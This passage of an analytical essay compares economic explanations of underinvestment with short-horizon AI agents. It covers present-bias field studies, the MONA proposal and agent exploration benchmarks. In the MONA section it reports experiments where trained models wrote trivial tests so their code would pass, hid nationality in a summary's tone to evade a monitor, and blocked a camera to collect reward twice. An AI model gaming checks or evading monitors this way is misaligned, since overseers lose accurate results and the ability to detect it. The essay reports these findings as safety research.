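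The estimate of 0.365 is less certain than the observed behaviour, because it depends on a model of what visits were worth to people. Some patients may have thought a check-up was not worth the trouble. Among 439 people who trusted the clinic and believed that monitoring helps, 19.5 percent of those with a half-price flexible contract went at least once, compared with 6.5 percent of those offered nothing. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it suggests doubts about the benefit kept others from going.

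Partial naivety makes commitment contracts risky for the people they are meant to help. Patients with the full-price fixed contract bought 136 visits and made 47, so each visit they made had to be worth 115 rupees for them to break even as a group. A similar scheme in the Philippines, which did better, let smokers deposit money they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. The offer raised the share who passed by 3 to 6 percentage points, but two thirds of those who signed up failed and lost their deposits.

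### Do surveys exaggerate present bias?

Survey questions about money also suggest that present bias is common among poor people, but a shortage of cash can produce the same answers. Cassidy (2018), in *Are the poor so present-biased?*, tested this with 525 women in rural Pakistan, all clients of a small-loan provider. Each woman received 1,000 rupees, about a day's household income, for taking part in two interviews. A lottery determined whether she got the money at the first interview or two weeks later.

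At the first interview, each woman chose between 400 rupees that day and a larger sum in two weeks, and then faced the same choice with both dates moved two weeks later. Women who had to wait for their fee were 31 percent more likely to look present-biased. A two-week delay in payment cannot have changed their underlying patience, so some of the measured present bias came from the shortage of cash.

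Women interviewed before the harvest were less consistent than those interviewed after it began, but mainly because more of them seemed unusually patient about the near future. Cassidy suggests that they were unsure of the crop or wanted to hide money from relatives. An earlier summary of the study, IGC's *Time-inconsistency, liquidity, and the demand for commitment savings products*, concluded that self-control probably had little effect on the women's finances. That goes too far, because the experiment tested a way of measuring present bias, not what determines saving. The summary's advice to offer commitment accounts after the harvest, when people have cash to spare, is more convincing.

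The same problem affects evidence that links impatience to health. Atmadja, Sills and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining environmental health behaviors*, surveyed over 10,000 households in Maharashtra, India. Households that discounted future money more steeply took fewer precautions, including cheap ones like handwashing, even after the researchers controlled for wealth and access to credit. But the survey measured impatience in general, not present bias, and households without formal credit gave more impatient answers.

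### What can a realistic β explain?

Experiments with work avoid much of this difficulty, because people cannot borrow effort as they can cash. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, pooled 220 estimates from experiments in which people divided money or tedious tasks between an earlier and a later date. They found present bias on average, a modest tendency for researchers to over-report it, and large differences between studies. Reddinger (2024), in *Temptation*, summarises their results, corrected for selective reporting, as no present bias for money and a β of 0.90 to 0.99 for work.

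Reddinger's own experiment suggests that the usual method, in which people make many choices and one is picked at random to count, hides some present bias. Online workers divided 360 counting tasks between one Wednesday and the next. They chose on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday, just before starting work. When each choice had a 10 percent chance of counting, β was 1.009, which means no present bias. When workers knew that their choice on the first Wednesday would count, β was 0.581. Decisions outside experiments usually count for certain, so 0.581 may be closer to everyday behaviour, but it is one result from one kind of task.

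Leaving aside ordinary discounting, a person with present bias β will accept an immediate cost for a later benefit only if the benefit is at least 1/β times the cost. The table shows what each estimate of β implies. The 0.79 estimate comes from another effort experiment, cited by Kremer and colleagues, in which 78 percent of people were present-biased.

| Evidence | β | Benefit needed per $1 of cost |
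|---|---|---|
| Pooled effort experiments (Imai and colleagues) | 0.90 to 0.99 | $1.01 to $1.11 |
| Effort experiment cited by Kremer and colleagues | 0.79 | $1.27 |
| Effort experiment, choice certain to count (Reddinger) | 0.58 | $1.72 |
| Clinic visits in Punjab (Bai and colleagues) | 0.365 | $2.74 |

A β of 0.9 would deter someone from an investment that barely pays, but not from one that returns 30 percent. Even a β of 0.365 cannot explain the refusal of a free vaccine or a $1 deworming pill whose benefits are many times the cost. The Nairobi households who would pay only $12 for a stove they expected to save them $89 in its first year would have a β of about 0.13 if present bias alone held them back. Kremer and colleagues agree that present bias alone cannot explain why people turn down such offers when they have to decide on the spot.

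Without a deadline, a small present bias can do much more damage, because the person compares acting today with acting tomorrow. Suppose getting vaccinated takes effort worth $10, and each day's delay adds risk worth 50 cents. With a β of 0.9, going tomorrow feels like a cost of 0.9 × $10.50, or $9.45, which is less than the $10 of going today, so she waits. If she believes every day that she will go tomorrow, she can wait a year and lose $182 to avoid $10 of effort. If she foresees her behaviour, she will delay at most two days, since a three-day delay would feel like a cost of $10.35.

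The size of the benefit doesn't enter her comparison, so a small reward on the day, or a discount that is about to end, can change her behaviour even when the investment is worth a great deal. Procrastination is also therefore a poor explanation for low demand when a researcher comes to the door with a one-time offer.

### How present bias and lack of cash reinforce each other

Present bias can also reduce investment by leaving people without savings. Kremer and colleagues describe how much a present-biased person values money in the next period with an effective discount factor:

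βδm + δ(1 − m),

where m is the share of an extra dollar that she expects to spend as soon as that period arrives. Suppose β is 0.8 and δ is 0.95. If she has plenty of savings, m is close to 0 and her effective discount factor is 0.95. If she lives hand to mouth, m is close to 1 and the factor falls to 0.76. With steady spending, she would need a return of about 5 percent to invest in the first case and 32 percent in the second, although her β is the same in both.

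A person who runs down her savings becomes less willing to invest, which leaves her short again. In the United States, people who receive food stamps eat 10 to 15 percent fewer calories by the end of the month than at the start. They know when the next payment is due, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation, and a patient household would spread its food more evenly. People who foresee that they will spend too much too soon may put their wealth into land or jewellery, which they cannot easily spend. This could explain why some households hold assets with low returns while passing up fertiliser.

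Kremer and colleagues conclude that when lack of cash stops people from buying preventive care, this can count as evidence for present bias. That is reasonable if they ran down their own savings, but families also run short because of illness, low pay or requests from relatives, and a trial that relieves the shortage does not show what caused it.

Present bias may also prolong wrong beliefs, because finding out the truth takes effort now and the benefits come later. A mother who keeps putting off a trip to ask what the fourth and fifth injections are for may go on thinking that her child does not need them.

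## Which explanation fits an AI system built to have a short horizon?

If developers train an agent to maximise only its next reward, that objective is enough to explain why it does not invest. The agent may also have too little memory or a wrong estimate of what investing would bring, but fixing those problems would not make it invest, because the benefit would still come after the next reward. Many agents, however, have a discount factor (γ) well above 0, which gives later rewards some weight, and for them the other explanations matter too.

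### What the four explanations become

| Explanation for people | Nearest equivalent in an AI agent | Where the comparison is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias or impatience | A low γ, or a reward that stops after a few steps | Designers choose γ, and it corresponds to δ, not β |
| Lack of cash or credit | Too few steps, too little computation or too little memory | An agent cannot usually borrow these against later reward |
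| Perceived return too low | A wrong estimate of what an untried action will yield | Some agents learn only which action scores best, so they have no separate estimate to correct |
| Risk aversion | A penalty for variable rewards or for failure | The standard objective contains no risk aversion unless a designer adds it |

The comparison between people and AI systems is weakest for a shortage of cash. A dollar matters more to a person who has few of them, but in the standard objective a unit of reward counts the same however much the agent already has. The agent therefore cannot be short of reward in the way a person can be short of cash.

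The meaning of γ also varies. Tannira and Bettencourt note that researchers often interpret it as the chance that the interaction continues for another step. Under that interpretation, a γ of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of stopping after each step. If the real chance is 1 percent, the agent has a wrong belief, not a short-sighted objective. Designers may also lower γ for technical reasons. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that a lower γ can have a regularising effect, which discourages an agent from fitting chance patterns in its training data. But lowering γ is not feasible when the task is long and rewards are rare.

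### A safe option and an untried one

Tannira and Bettencourt treat exploration as an investment whose return is information. Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. A risky option gives 1 at every step if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and one try reveals which. The chance that it is good is 0.3.

Trying the risky option pays 0.3 on average, so it costs 0.2 compared with playing safe. If the option turns out to be bad, the agent goes back to the safe one. If it is good, the agent earns 0.5 more at every later step, so the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 per step. With discounting, the later gains add up to

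0.15 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.15γ/(1 − γ),

which is more than 0.2 only if γ is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

Suppose the agent wrongly puts the chance of a good option at 0.2. Trying then seems to lose 0.3 and gain only 0.1 per later step, so γ would have to be above 0.75 for trying to seem worthwhile. An agent with a γ of 0.7 refuses on the wrong estimate but tries the option once it has the correct estimate. The table compares this agent with others that refuse for different reasons.

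| Agent | Later gain it expects from trying | Cost of trying | What would change its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.7, correct estimate | 0.35 | 0.20 | (already tries) |
| γ = 0.7, puts the chance at 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.30 | The correct estimate |
| γ = 0.7, cannot remember the result | 0 | 0.20 | Memory |
| γ = 0.7, penalty of 0.3 if the option pays nothing | 0.35 | 0.41 | Removing the penalty |
| No discounting, but reward stops after two steps | 0.15 | 0.20 | One more step of reward |
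| γ = 0, correct estimate | 0 | 0.20 | Only a higher payoff now |

The agent without memory is more like the Kenyan savers who had nowhere safe to keep their money than like a family that cannot borrow, because it can make the investment but cannot carry the benefit forward. An agent whose reward stops after two steps is correct to refuse the investment if the task really ends there, but if the task continues and only the training reward stops, the objective is too short.

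Information can change what an agent with a γ of 0 chooses, but only if it concerns the immediate reward. If the true chance of a good option were 0.6, trying would yield a higher immediate reward than the safe option, and the agent would switch once it learned this. To test whether an agent responds to information about later returns, researchers therefore have to hold the immediate reward fixed. Jensen's trial had a similar problem, because his statement also lowered some boys' estimates of what they would give up in the next few years.

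A γ that looks high can still be too low if the agent needs several observations before it learns anything useful. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares two planning agents, one of which receives extra credit for reducing its uncertainty. With a γ of 0.9, the extra credit made no difference, and both agents made about six observations in a simulated diagnosis task and about two in a task like the one above. With a γ of 0.99, the agent with the extra credit had a success rate 7 percentage points higher in the diagnosis task and 22 points higher in the other. Rewarding information therefore does little if most of the reward comes so late that it is heavily discounted. A higher γ also led language-model agents to explore more in *Learning to Explore* (2026), although they collected redundant information when γ was close to 1.

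### Why a loan would not help but a reward paid now would

A loan can lead a present-biased person to invest because it moves the cost into the future. It would not lead an agent with a γ of 0 to invest, even though the agent would accept any interest rate, since repayment has no weight for it. If the agent receives one extra unit of reward now, to be repaid later, the safe option is still worth 0.2 more to it than the risky one.

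A loan larger than 0.2 could work if the agent received it only when it tried the risky option. But a gift of the same size would work equally well, so the effect would come from the immediate payment, not the credit. Lending the agent more computation would not help, because it could calculate the later gain more accurately but would still multiply it by zero.

An immediate reward of 0.25 is enough to get the agent to try the risky option, much as a kilogram of lentils was enough for some parents in Udaipur. The same bonus would also work on every other agent in the table that refuses, so its success would not identify the cause. A researcher would learn more by first correcting the estimate, adding memory or removing the penalty, and seeing whether the agent then invests without a bonus. The cause matters because a bonus would get the agent without memory to try the risky option, but that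 agent could not use what it found.

The size and timing of the bonus also matter, because a good bonus has to reflect what the action is worth later. If the designer gave a bonus of 0.6 for every use of the risky option instead of only the first, the agent would keep choosing that option even after finding out that it was bad, since 0.6 is more than 0.5.

### An overseer's approval as a payment now

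Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a reward of this kind in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). In its basic form, training uses a γ of 0, and the reward for each action is the ordinary immediate reward plus approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent maximises this sum, so it can take actions whose benefits come later without giving any weight to later rewards itself.

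In the earlier example, an overseer who discounts with a γ of 0.9 would value the information from one try, relative to always playing safe, at 0.15 × 9 = 1.35. Approval of that size far outweighs the 0.2 that the agent gives up. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval for each action equals the reward that the best possible policy would go on to earn, the short-sighted agent will act optimally. It then maximises immediate reward plus the best later reward, which is what a far-sighted agent would maximise.

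Real overseers do not know this amount, and their mistakes affect what the agent does. If the overseer thought the risky option had only a 2 percent chance of being good, approval for trying it would be worth 0.09, so the agent would not try it. The overseer, not the agent, would then need information about returns, which would be useful again.

Giving the agent a higher γ would be simpler. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this because a far-sighted agent may also invest in reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designer would not want. They tested this in three settings, using the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA.

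In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model received less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

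In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and accepted or rejected them from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinarily trained model learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone and used the tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the model's decisions changed. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

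In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but an agent that first blocked the camera could earn the reward twice. Agents with a longer horizon learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

Trivial tests, a slanted summary and a blocked camera are all investments, because each prepares for a higher reward later. A longer horizon made the agents invest more, but in things their designers did not want. The researchers built these artificial settings to provoke reward hacking, so the results show that the problem can occur but don't measure how often it does.

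### What does MONA cost?

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA agents to earn less measured reward than ordinary agents, almost by definition. Their example is "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder. An overseer who agreed with them would have withheld approval, and a MONA agent would probably never have learned the move. This problem is serious for investments whose value nobody recognises in advance, but smaller for exploration in general, because an overseer can see that an experiment is worth trying without knowing how it will turn out.

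The overseer could avoid such mistakes by waiting to see how each action turns out, but that would bring back the original problem. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the outcome after a fixed copy of the model finished the job, the agent again learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. The overseer therefore has to base approval on a forecast of the action's value, not on its results.

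When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to approval in the camera task, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but this also made it more likely to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced perfect approval with approval from a simple trained model.

| Camera task | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
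| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row probably overstates the harm from imperfect approval. Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly reported single runs. The short training also makes the absence of reward hacking less impressive, because an agent that has learned to do very little has probably not learned to hack its reward either.

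MONA also does not prevent reward hacking that takes a single step, such as flattering a user. Farquhar and colleagues proposed it for future systems whose plans people might be unable to check. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct.

### When a short-sighted score misses the tools it needs

An AI system with a distant final goal can also underinvest if it chooses each step by a score that counts only short-term gains. Automated research systems often pick the experiment they expect to provide the most information for its cost. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) shows that this rule can fail when the best experiment requires a tool the system has not yet built.

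Suppose a system has to answer a yes-or-no question with 95 percent confidence. A weak test uses 1 unit of resources and gives the right answer 51 percent of the time. A perfect test also uses 1 unit, but the system must first build three tools in order, using 3 units for each, which brings the total to 10. By Hassoon and Dredze's formula, the system would have to repeat the weak test about 3,300 times.

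A system that looks two steps ahead will still choose the weak test, which provides a little information. Building the first tool provides none within two steps, so it scores the same as paying 3 for nothing, which is always worse than the weak test. The system therefore never builds the first tool, and never gets close enough to the perfect test to take its value into account. Looking further ahead solves this problem, but no fixed horizon is long enough for every problem. Hassoon and Dredze prove that for any fixed horizon, there are problems with longer chains of tools in which the cost of the short-sighted rule is an arbitrarily large multiple of the optimal cost.

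They also ran simulations in which a system had to work out what a hidden circuit did. It had a budget of 30 and could build two tools at a cost of 3 each. A planner that counted the cost of missing tools found the answer in all 100 trials, at an average cost of 9.2. A rule that looked one step ahead built nothing and failed in all 100. Both used the same model of the circuit and the same method for updating it, so a difference in beliefs cannot explain the result. When the researchers varied the horizon and the length of the chain, a planner succeeded only if its horizon extended at least one step beyond the last tool.

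Computation could be the real limit in such cases, and the simulations help to separate the two explanations. The one-step rule still failed every time when it was given five times as many samples to estimate information gain. Extra computation did help a general search method that simulated many sequences of actions and knew what each tool made possible. This method never found the answer with 100 simulations per decision and always found it with 300. With five tools to build, it needed 3,000. More computation therefore helps a system that searches too little, but only if its score includes the later benefit.

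The proof depends on strong assumptions: building a tool reveals nothing about the question, the perfect test makes no errors, and the direct route is much more expensive than building. In the simulations, the successful planner also knew in advance which tools it needed, which real researchers often don't. When the cheap test was informative enough, the one-step rule always succeeded and building was unnecessary. Hassoon and Dredze do not claim that real scientific problems often contain long chains of this kind. Their result shows that a correct model is not enough to prevent underinvestment, but not how much underinvestment there is.

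### Whose loss is it?

One correct objection to this comparison is that an agent trained with a discount factor (γ) of 0 is not underinvesting, because the later benefit is worth nothing to it. The agent is extremely impatient, but it does not depart from any plan of its own.

The loss is the designer's if the designer wanted the later reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats the goal as the designer's, and the reward and discounts as things the designer gives the agent, which need not match that goal. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes research on agents with limited ability to reason, which can do better at the designer's task when they pursue a different reward from the one the designer cares about. A designer who sets γ to 0 to prevent reward hacking may likewise decide that doing so is worth the lost investment, but one who lowered γ only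 to make training easier may have lost more than intended.

The objection does not apply to every short-horizon system. The agent with a γ of 0.7 and a wrong estimate does worse by its own measure, because trying the risky option would give it a discounted net gain of 0.15. The loss may also continue, since an agent that never tries the option gets no evidence that its estimate is wrong. The research system that does not build tools fails at its own goal of reaching an answer with few resources.

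Some agents depart from their own plans even though their objective contains no β. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) describes an agent that counts rewards only in the current step and the next one, a window that moves forward with each step. At the first step, it plans to move on and collect a reward of 2/3 at the second. At the second step, the window includes a third step, and moving on again looks better than collecting. The agent postpones collecting forever and earns nothing, much like a person who plans every day to get vaccinated tomorrow.

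A constant γ prevents this, and so does a fixed end date, as *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) also notes. An agent that counts only the current step avoids it too, because it makes no plans that it could later abandon. The agent with the moving window would benefit from a commitment device. If it could bind itself at the first step to collect at the second, it would earn 2/3 instead of nothing.

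## What do tests of AI agents show about why they invest too little?

Some of the agents tested are designed to pursue a short-term objective. Others are scored on the whole of a long task, yet still take whatever looks best at the moment. Economists' explanations of why people underinvest are more relevant to these greedy agents, because their objective rewards investment.

### Cutting the horizon, the memory and the repetition

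In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested agents with a short objective by changing one condition at a time. They trained a language model, with no bonus for exploring, on two simple games. In one, it chose among three slot machines with different odds. In the other, it crossed a small grid with holes and earned more the faster it reached the goal. The odds or the grid stayed the same for about 30 rounds on average, so what the agent learned early could help it later. A score of 1 matches a player who knows the best moves, and 0 matches random play.

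| Condition | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, full memory, about 30 rounds | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| No weight on later rounds | About the same | 0.41 |
| A quarter of the memory | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| A sixteenth of the memory | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| New odds or grid after every round | 0.04 | −0.05 |

When the weight on later rounds was removed, the agent's score fell by about two fifths in the grid but hardly changed with the slot machines. This was because, with the slot machines, the agent varied its choices when it had little experience and settled on one machine as evidence built up. Its exploration was a by-product of how it handled uncertainty, not an investment. The fact that an agent explores to some extent is therefore poor evidence that it has a long horizon.

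The memory results are harder to interpret. An agent that forgets what it found will score badly no matter how much it explores, so the low scores don't show that it explored less.

A long horizon may not be enough to make agents invest either. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) describes agents trained to maximize their total reward over many rounds that still learn to avoid exploring. Because they don't explore, they can't learn to use what exploring would reveal, so exploring never increases their total reward, however long training lasts.

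### How a short horizon can cause wrong beliefs

Rentschler and Roberts trained their agents on randomly chosen actions, so the data covered options that a greedy agent would have skipped. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies what happens when a decision maker learns only from its own choices.

In one example, an automated system sets the level of advertising x in each period. Suppose average sales are 10 + 10x and advertising costs x²/2. The system is given the form of these equations but has to estimate both 10s. Its most profitable choice for the current period is to set x equal to its estimate of the second 10, the return to advertising.

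Suppose an AI agent believes that sales are 26 + 8x, where x is its level of investment. It sets x to 8 and expects sales of 90, which is what it gets on average, so it sees no evidence that its belief is wrong. If it set x to 10, it would expect sales of 106 and get 110, which would help correct the belief. But it expects that change to cut its profit from 58 to 56, although profit would actually rise to 60. An agent that maximizes only current-period profit therefore won't try 10.

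Kaji and colleagues prove that the system generally does not learn the true return to advertising, even though random changes in sales keep moving its estimate and therefore its advertising. A small revision to the estimate leads to a small change in advertising, which produces even less information, and the variation dies out before the system has learned the true return. They simulated 2,000 advertisers who began with the same beliefs, centred on the true return. After 5,000 periods, 56 percent underestimated the return and 44 percent overestimated it. The theorem does not imply that such errors are large, and in the example above the system loses only 2 out of a possible 60.

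A short horizon can therefore lead to a wrong belief, just as present bias can leave people short of cash. If a researcher told this system the true return, it would choose correctly at once, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the horizon had nothing to do with the mistake.

A longer horizon does not fully solve the problem. The companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026), covers decision makers who value what they will learn. With any discount factor below 1, they also generally stop experimenting before they know the true return, because the gain from further precision eventually falls below the payoff they give up to get it. Stopping maximises their own discounted payoff, so they are not underinvesting, and a remaining error does not prove that an agent is short-sighted. Both papers assume that decision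 makers learn only from their own actions. Outside data or compulsory experiments could change the result.

### Language models that knew what to try and did not try it

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma2 language model. They gave each model 50 presses on a set of buttons with different average rewards and told it to maximise its total reward. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried four on average and the two larger ones tried six or seven. The models then kept pressing the best button they had found.

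Not knowing a better method does not explain this. The researchers asked the largest model to use a standard formula that adds a bonus to the average reward of buttons it has rarely pressed. The model's calculations identified the right button 87 percent of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it pressed the best button it had already tried. The experiment did not vary when rewards arrived, so this apparent failure of self-control is not evidence of present bias.

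A bonus for pressing untried buttons during training raised the share of buttons tried from 50 to 70 percent, and letting a small model write more reasoning before each press also improved its results. The largest gain came from making the models press every button once at the start, after which the largest model did almost as well as the formula. That model could use evidence once it had some, so its main weakness was in gathering evidence.

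### Planning one period at a time

Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, found a similar gap in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a way to narrow it. They took mathematical problems with known solutions and had a language model turn each one into a business task with software tools. In one task, the agent stocks a shelf with sports equipment for nine days from a single budget. The listed values are misleading, but the agent can look up what each item will earn on each day. The score is 1 for the best possible result with full information and 0 for the result of trusting the visible figures and dividing any shared budget evenly over the days.

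The researchers presented five families of problems in three ways, before and after training the model.

| Form of the problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Written out in full, for a single answer | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Acted out step by step, hidden figures revealed at the start | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Acted out step by step, figures hidden until looked up | 0.204 | 0.815 |

The untrained model could solve the problems on paper. Revealing the hidden figures raised its step-by-step score by only 0.027, so missing information explains little of its failure. Its difficulty was carrying out a plan over a series of decisions that affected one another.

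In one run of a seven-period task, the untrained model looked up all eight items, wrote "For each period, find best combination," and spent 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three periods. It scored 0, while the trained model planned all seven periods together and scored 1. In another run, the untrained model wrote that it needed to look up the items but checked only four of the eight before it started buying. It then had too little budget left for an item that became valuable later. The trained model checked all eight first and again scored 1.

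The closest human parallel may be narrow bracketing (judging each choice in isolation). The task rewarded results over the full span, and the model had enough money for a good plan, but it treated each period as a separate problem.

The untrained model could also invest too much. In a search task, it found the best option within two inspections but paid for all 14, for a total of 134. The trained model chose the same option after eight inspections costing 27. The researchers picked these runs as illustrations, so they do not show how common each mistake is.

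Training used reinforcement learning on 2,200 tasks in stock control, delivery routing and bargaining, and the model received a single score at the end of each task. It also improved on kinds of task it had not trained on, including the shelf-stocking tasks, where its score rose from 0.117 to 0.843. More frequent use of a coding tool explained only 0.030 of the average gain of 0.443 across eight task families. In a simulated online business that ran for 365 days, the average final balance over five runs more than tripled.

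The gain was much smaller in the search tasks, where every inspection costs money. The score rose only from 0.310 to 0.376, though even a perfect agent could not reach 1, because that would require hindsight. Shen and colleagues also report only one training run, and training on the end-of-task score could have improved planning, record-keeping or both. The training therefore shows that the weakness can be corrected, but it doesn't identify the cause.

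### What do newer models do?

A stronger model does not automatically close the gap. Qwen3.7-Max, without this training, scored 0.999 on the written problems and 0.429 when it had to act. But the best current models can choose experiments very efficiently. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed model wrote the code. Each tested model had 40 hours on one high-end chip per problem, so every experiment left less time for others.

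Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert to attempt each problem (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means roughly that it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. Newer models also made better use of the whole budget. Only 21 percent of GPT-5's runs improved after the first 30 hours, compared with 43 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 often kept adjusting the settings of their first workable solution, much as Gemma2 kept pressing a familiar button.

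Some underinvestment in information remains. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Repeating an experiment does not raise the score directly, but it can prevent hours of work on a false lead.

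When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. In almost every run, Opus 5.0 and an older model built their own tests to replace the missing scores, so they did invest in measurement when they could not do without it.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six leading models propose 415 small experiments in language research, and model auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they did better than taking the experiment written first. Producing good experiments and knowing which to run may be different skills. TasteVal measures the result of a whole series of experiments, so a model could do well on it by learning quickly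 from mediocre first choices.

### Why not simply reward information?

If agents gather too little information, designers could reward them for gathering it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows how such rewards can fail even when an agent maximises them perfectly.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display. Or it can keep the display on, which shows a digit the agent can change with buttons and a colour that changes at random. Neither the digit nor the colour reveals anything about the alarm. Rewards for seeing rare or unpredictable things favour the display, because its output keeps varying and the colour never becomes predictable. A reward for influencing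 future observations also favours it, because the agent can change the digit.

Rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs works better, but the agent's choice depends on how those changes are measured. Suppose one action reveals four unknown bits at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the sixteen possibilities, the first action earns 1.875 and the second earns 1 per bit, or 3 in total, so the agent chooses to learn less. If the reward is the standard measure of information gain, the actions earn 4 and 3, and the agent chooses to learn all four bits.

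With the alarm, an agent guided by information gain inspects at any discount factor below 1. Without discounting, inspecting and waiting earn the same total, because an agent that waits long enough becomes almost certain anyway. Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain ranks policies correctly when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability. They built their examples to expose failures, so these do not show how often such failures occur in practice.

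Even a perfect measure of information would not include its value. The bonus in the button experiment helped because the models were trying too few buttons. The same kind of bonus would have hurt the agent that paid for all 14 inspections.

### A test that could separate the causes

Drawing on field trials, researchers could test more directly why an agent underinvests. They could give it a task in which it divides a budget over ten periods and can pay early on to inspect its options, then change only the horizon, the budget, the stated return or the loss from failure.

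| Change | What more inspection would suggest | Which studies have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon: give later rewards more weight in training, or require a plan for all ten periods before the first action | The objective or the planning stopped too soon | Rentschler and Roberts (weight on later rounds) |
| Budget: allow more memory or computation | The agent lacked resources | Rentschler and Roberts (memory); Schmied and colleagues and Jaffe and Sherburn (reasoning) |
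| Stated return: say how much agents that inspect first earn on average | The agent underestimated what inspecting is worth | None of these |
| Cost of failure: pay the average reward on the first try of an option, but still reveal the real result | The agent was avoiding risk | None of these |

Shen and colleagues revealed the hidden figures, which gave the agent what it would have learned by inspecting. Jensen instead stated the return, telling students what schooling paid but leaving them to get the schooling themselves. The insurance in the last row changes neither the average reward nor the information, so it should not affect the choices of an agent that is indifferent to risk.

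Researchers should record the final score as well as the number of inspections, because more inspection is not always better. They can restart the same model from the same point with one thing changed, and repeat each version many times to average out chance. Economists can't do this with students, because they can never see the same student both with and without a loan.

Tests that make one change at a time will miss an agent with two problems, so the next step is to test the changes in pairs, with four groups for each pair: neither change, each change alone, and both. For example, the agent that chose between a safe option and an untried one might have a γ of 0.5 and put the chance that the untried option is good at 0.2, when it is really 0.3. This agent tries the option only if its estimate is corrected and its γ is raised to 0.7.

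Shen and colleagues' results already form one such set of four groups, because they tested the model with and without training, and with and without the figures revealed. Revealing the figures added 0.027 to the score before training and 0.060 after it, so poor planning was not hiding a large effect of missing information. Another of their experiments shows why the changes need to be made separately. When they increased a task from 6 items over 5 periods to 11 items over 11, the untrained model's score fell from 0.432 to 0.085, but either change could have caused the fall.

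When an agent learns from its own choices, it also matters when its horizon is lengthened. Researchers could lengthen the horizon from the start for some copies of an agent, and only after their beliefs have settled for others. If only the early change helps, the short horizon probably caused underinvestment by keeping the agent from collecting evidence. In that case, giving correct information to the copies that were changed late should help them.

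The stated-return test needs more comparison groups, because a language model may treat a sentence about the value of inspecting as an instruction to inspect, just as Dominican students responded to videos that praised education without giving wage figures. Some copies of the model should therefore get equally encouraging text with no numbers, and others should get a figure so low that inspecting is not worthwhile. If the model inspects more in all these groups, it is responding to the hint rather than to the stated return.
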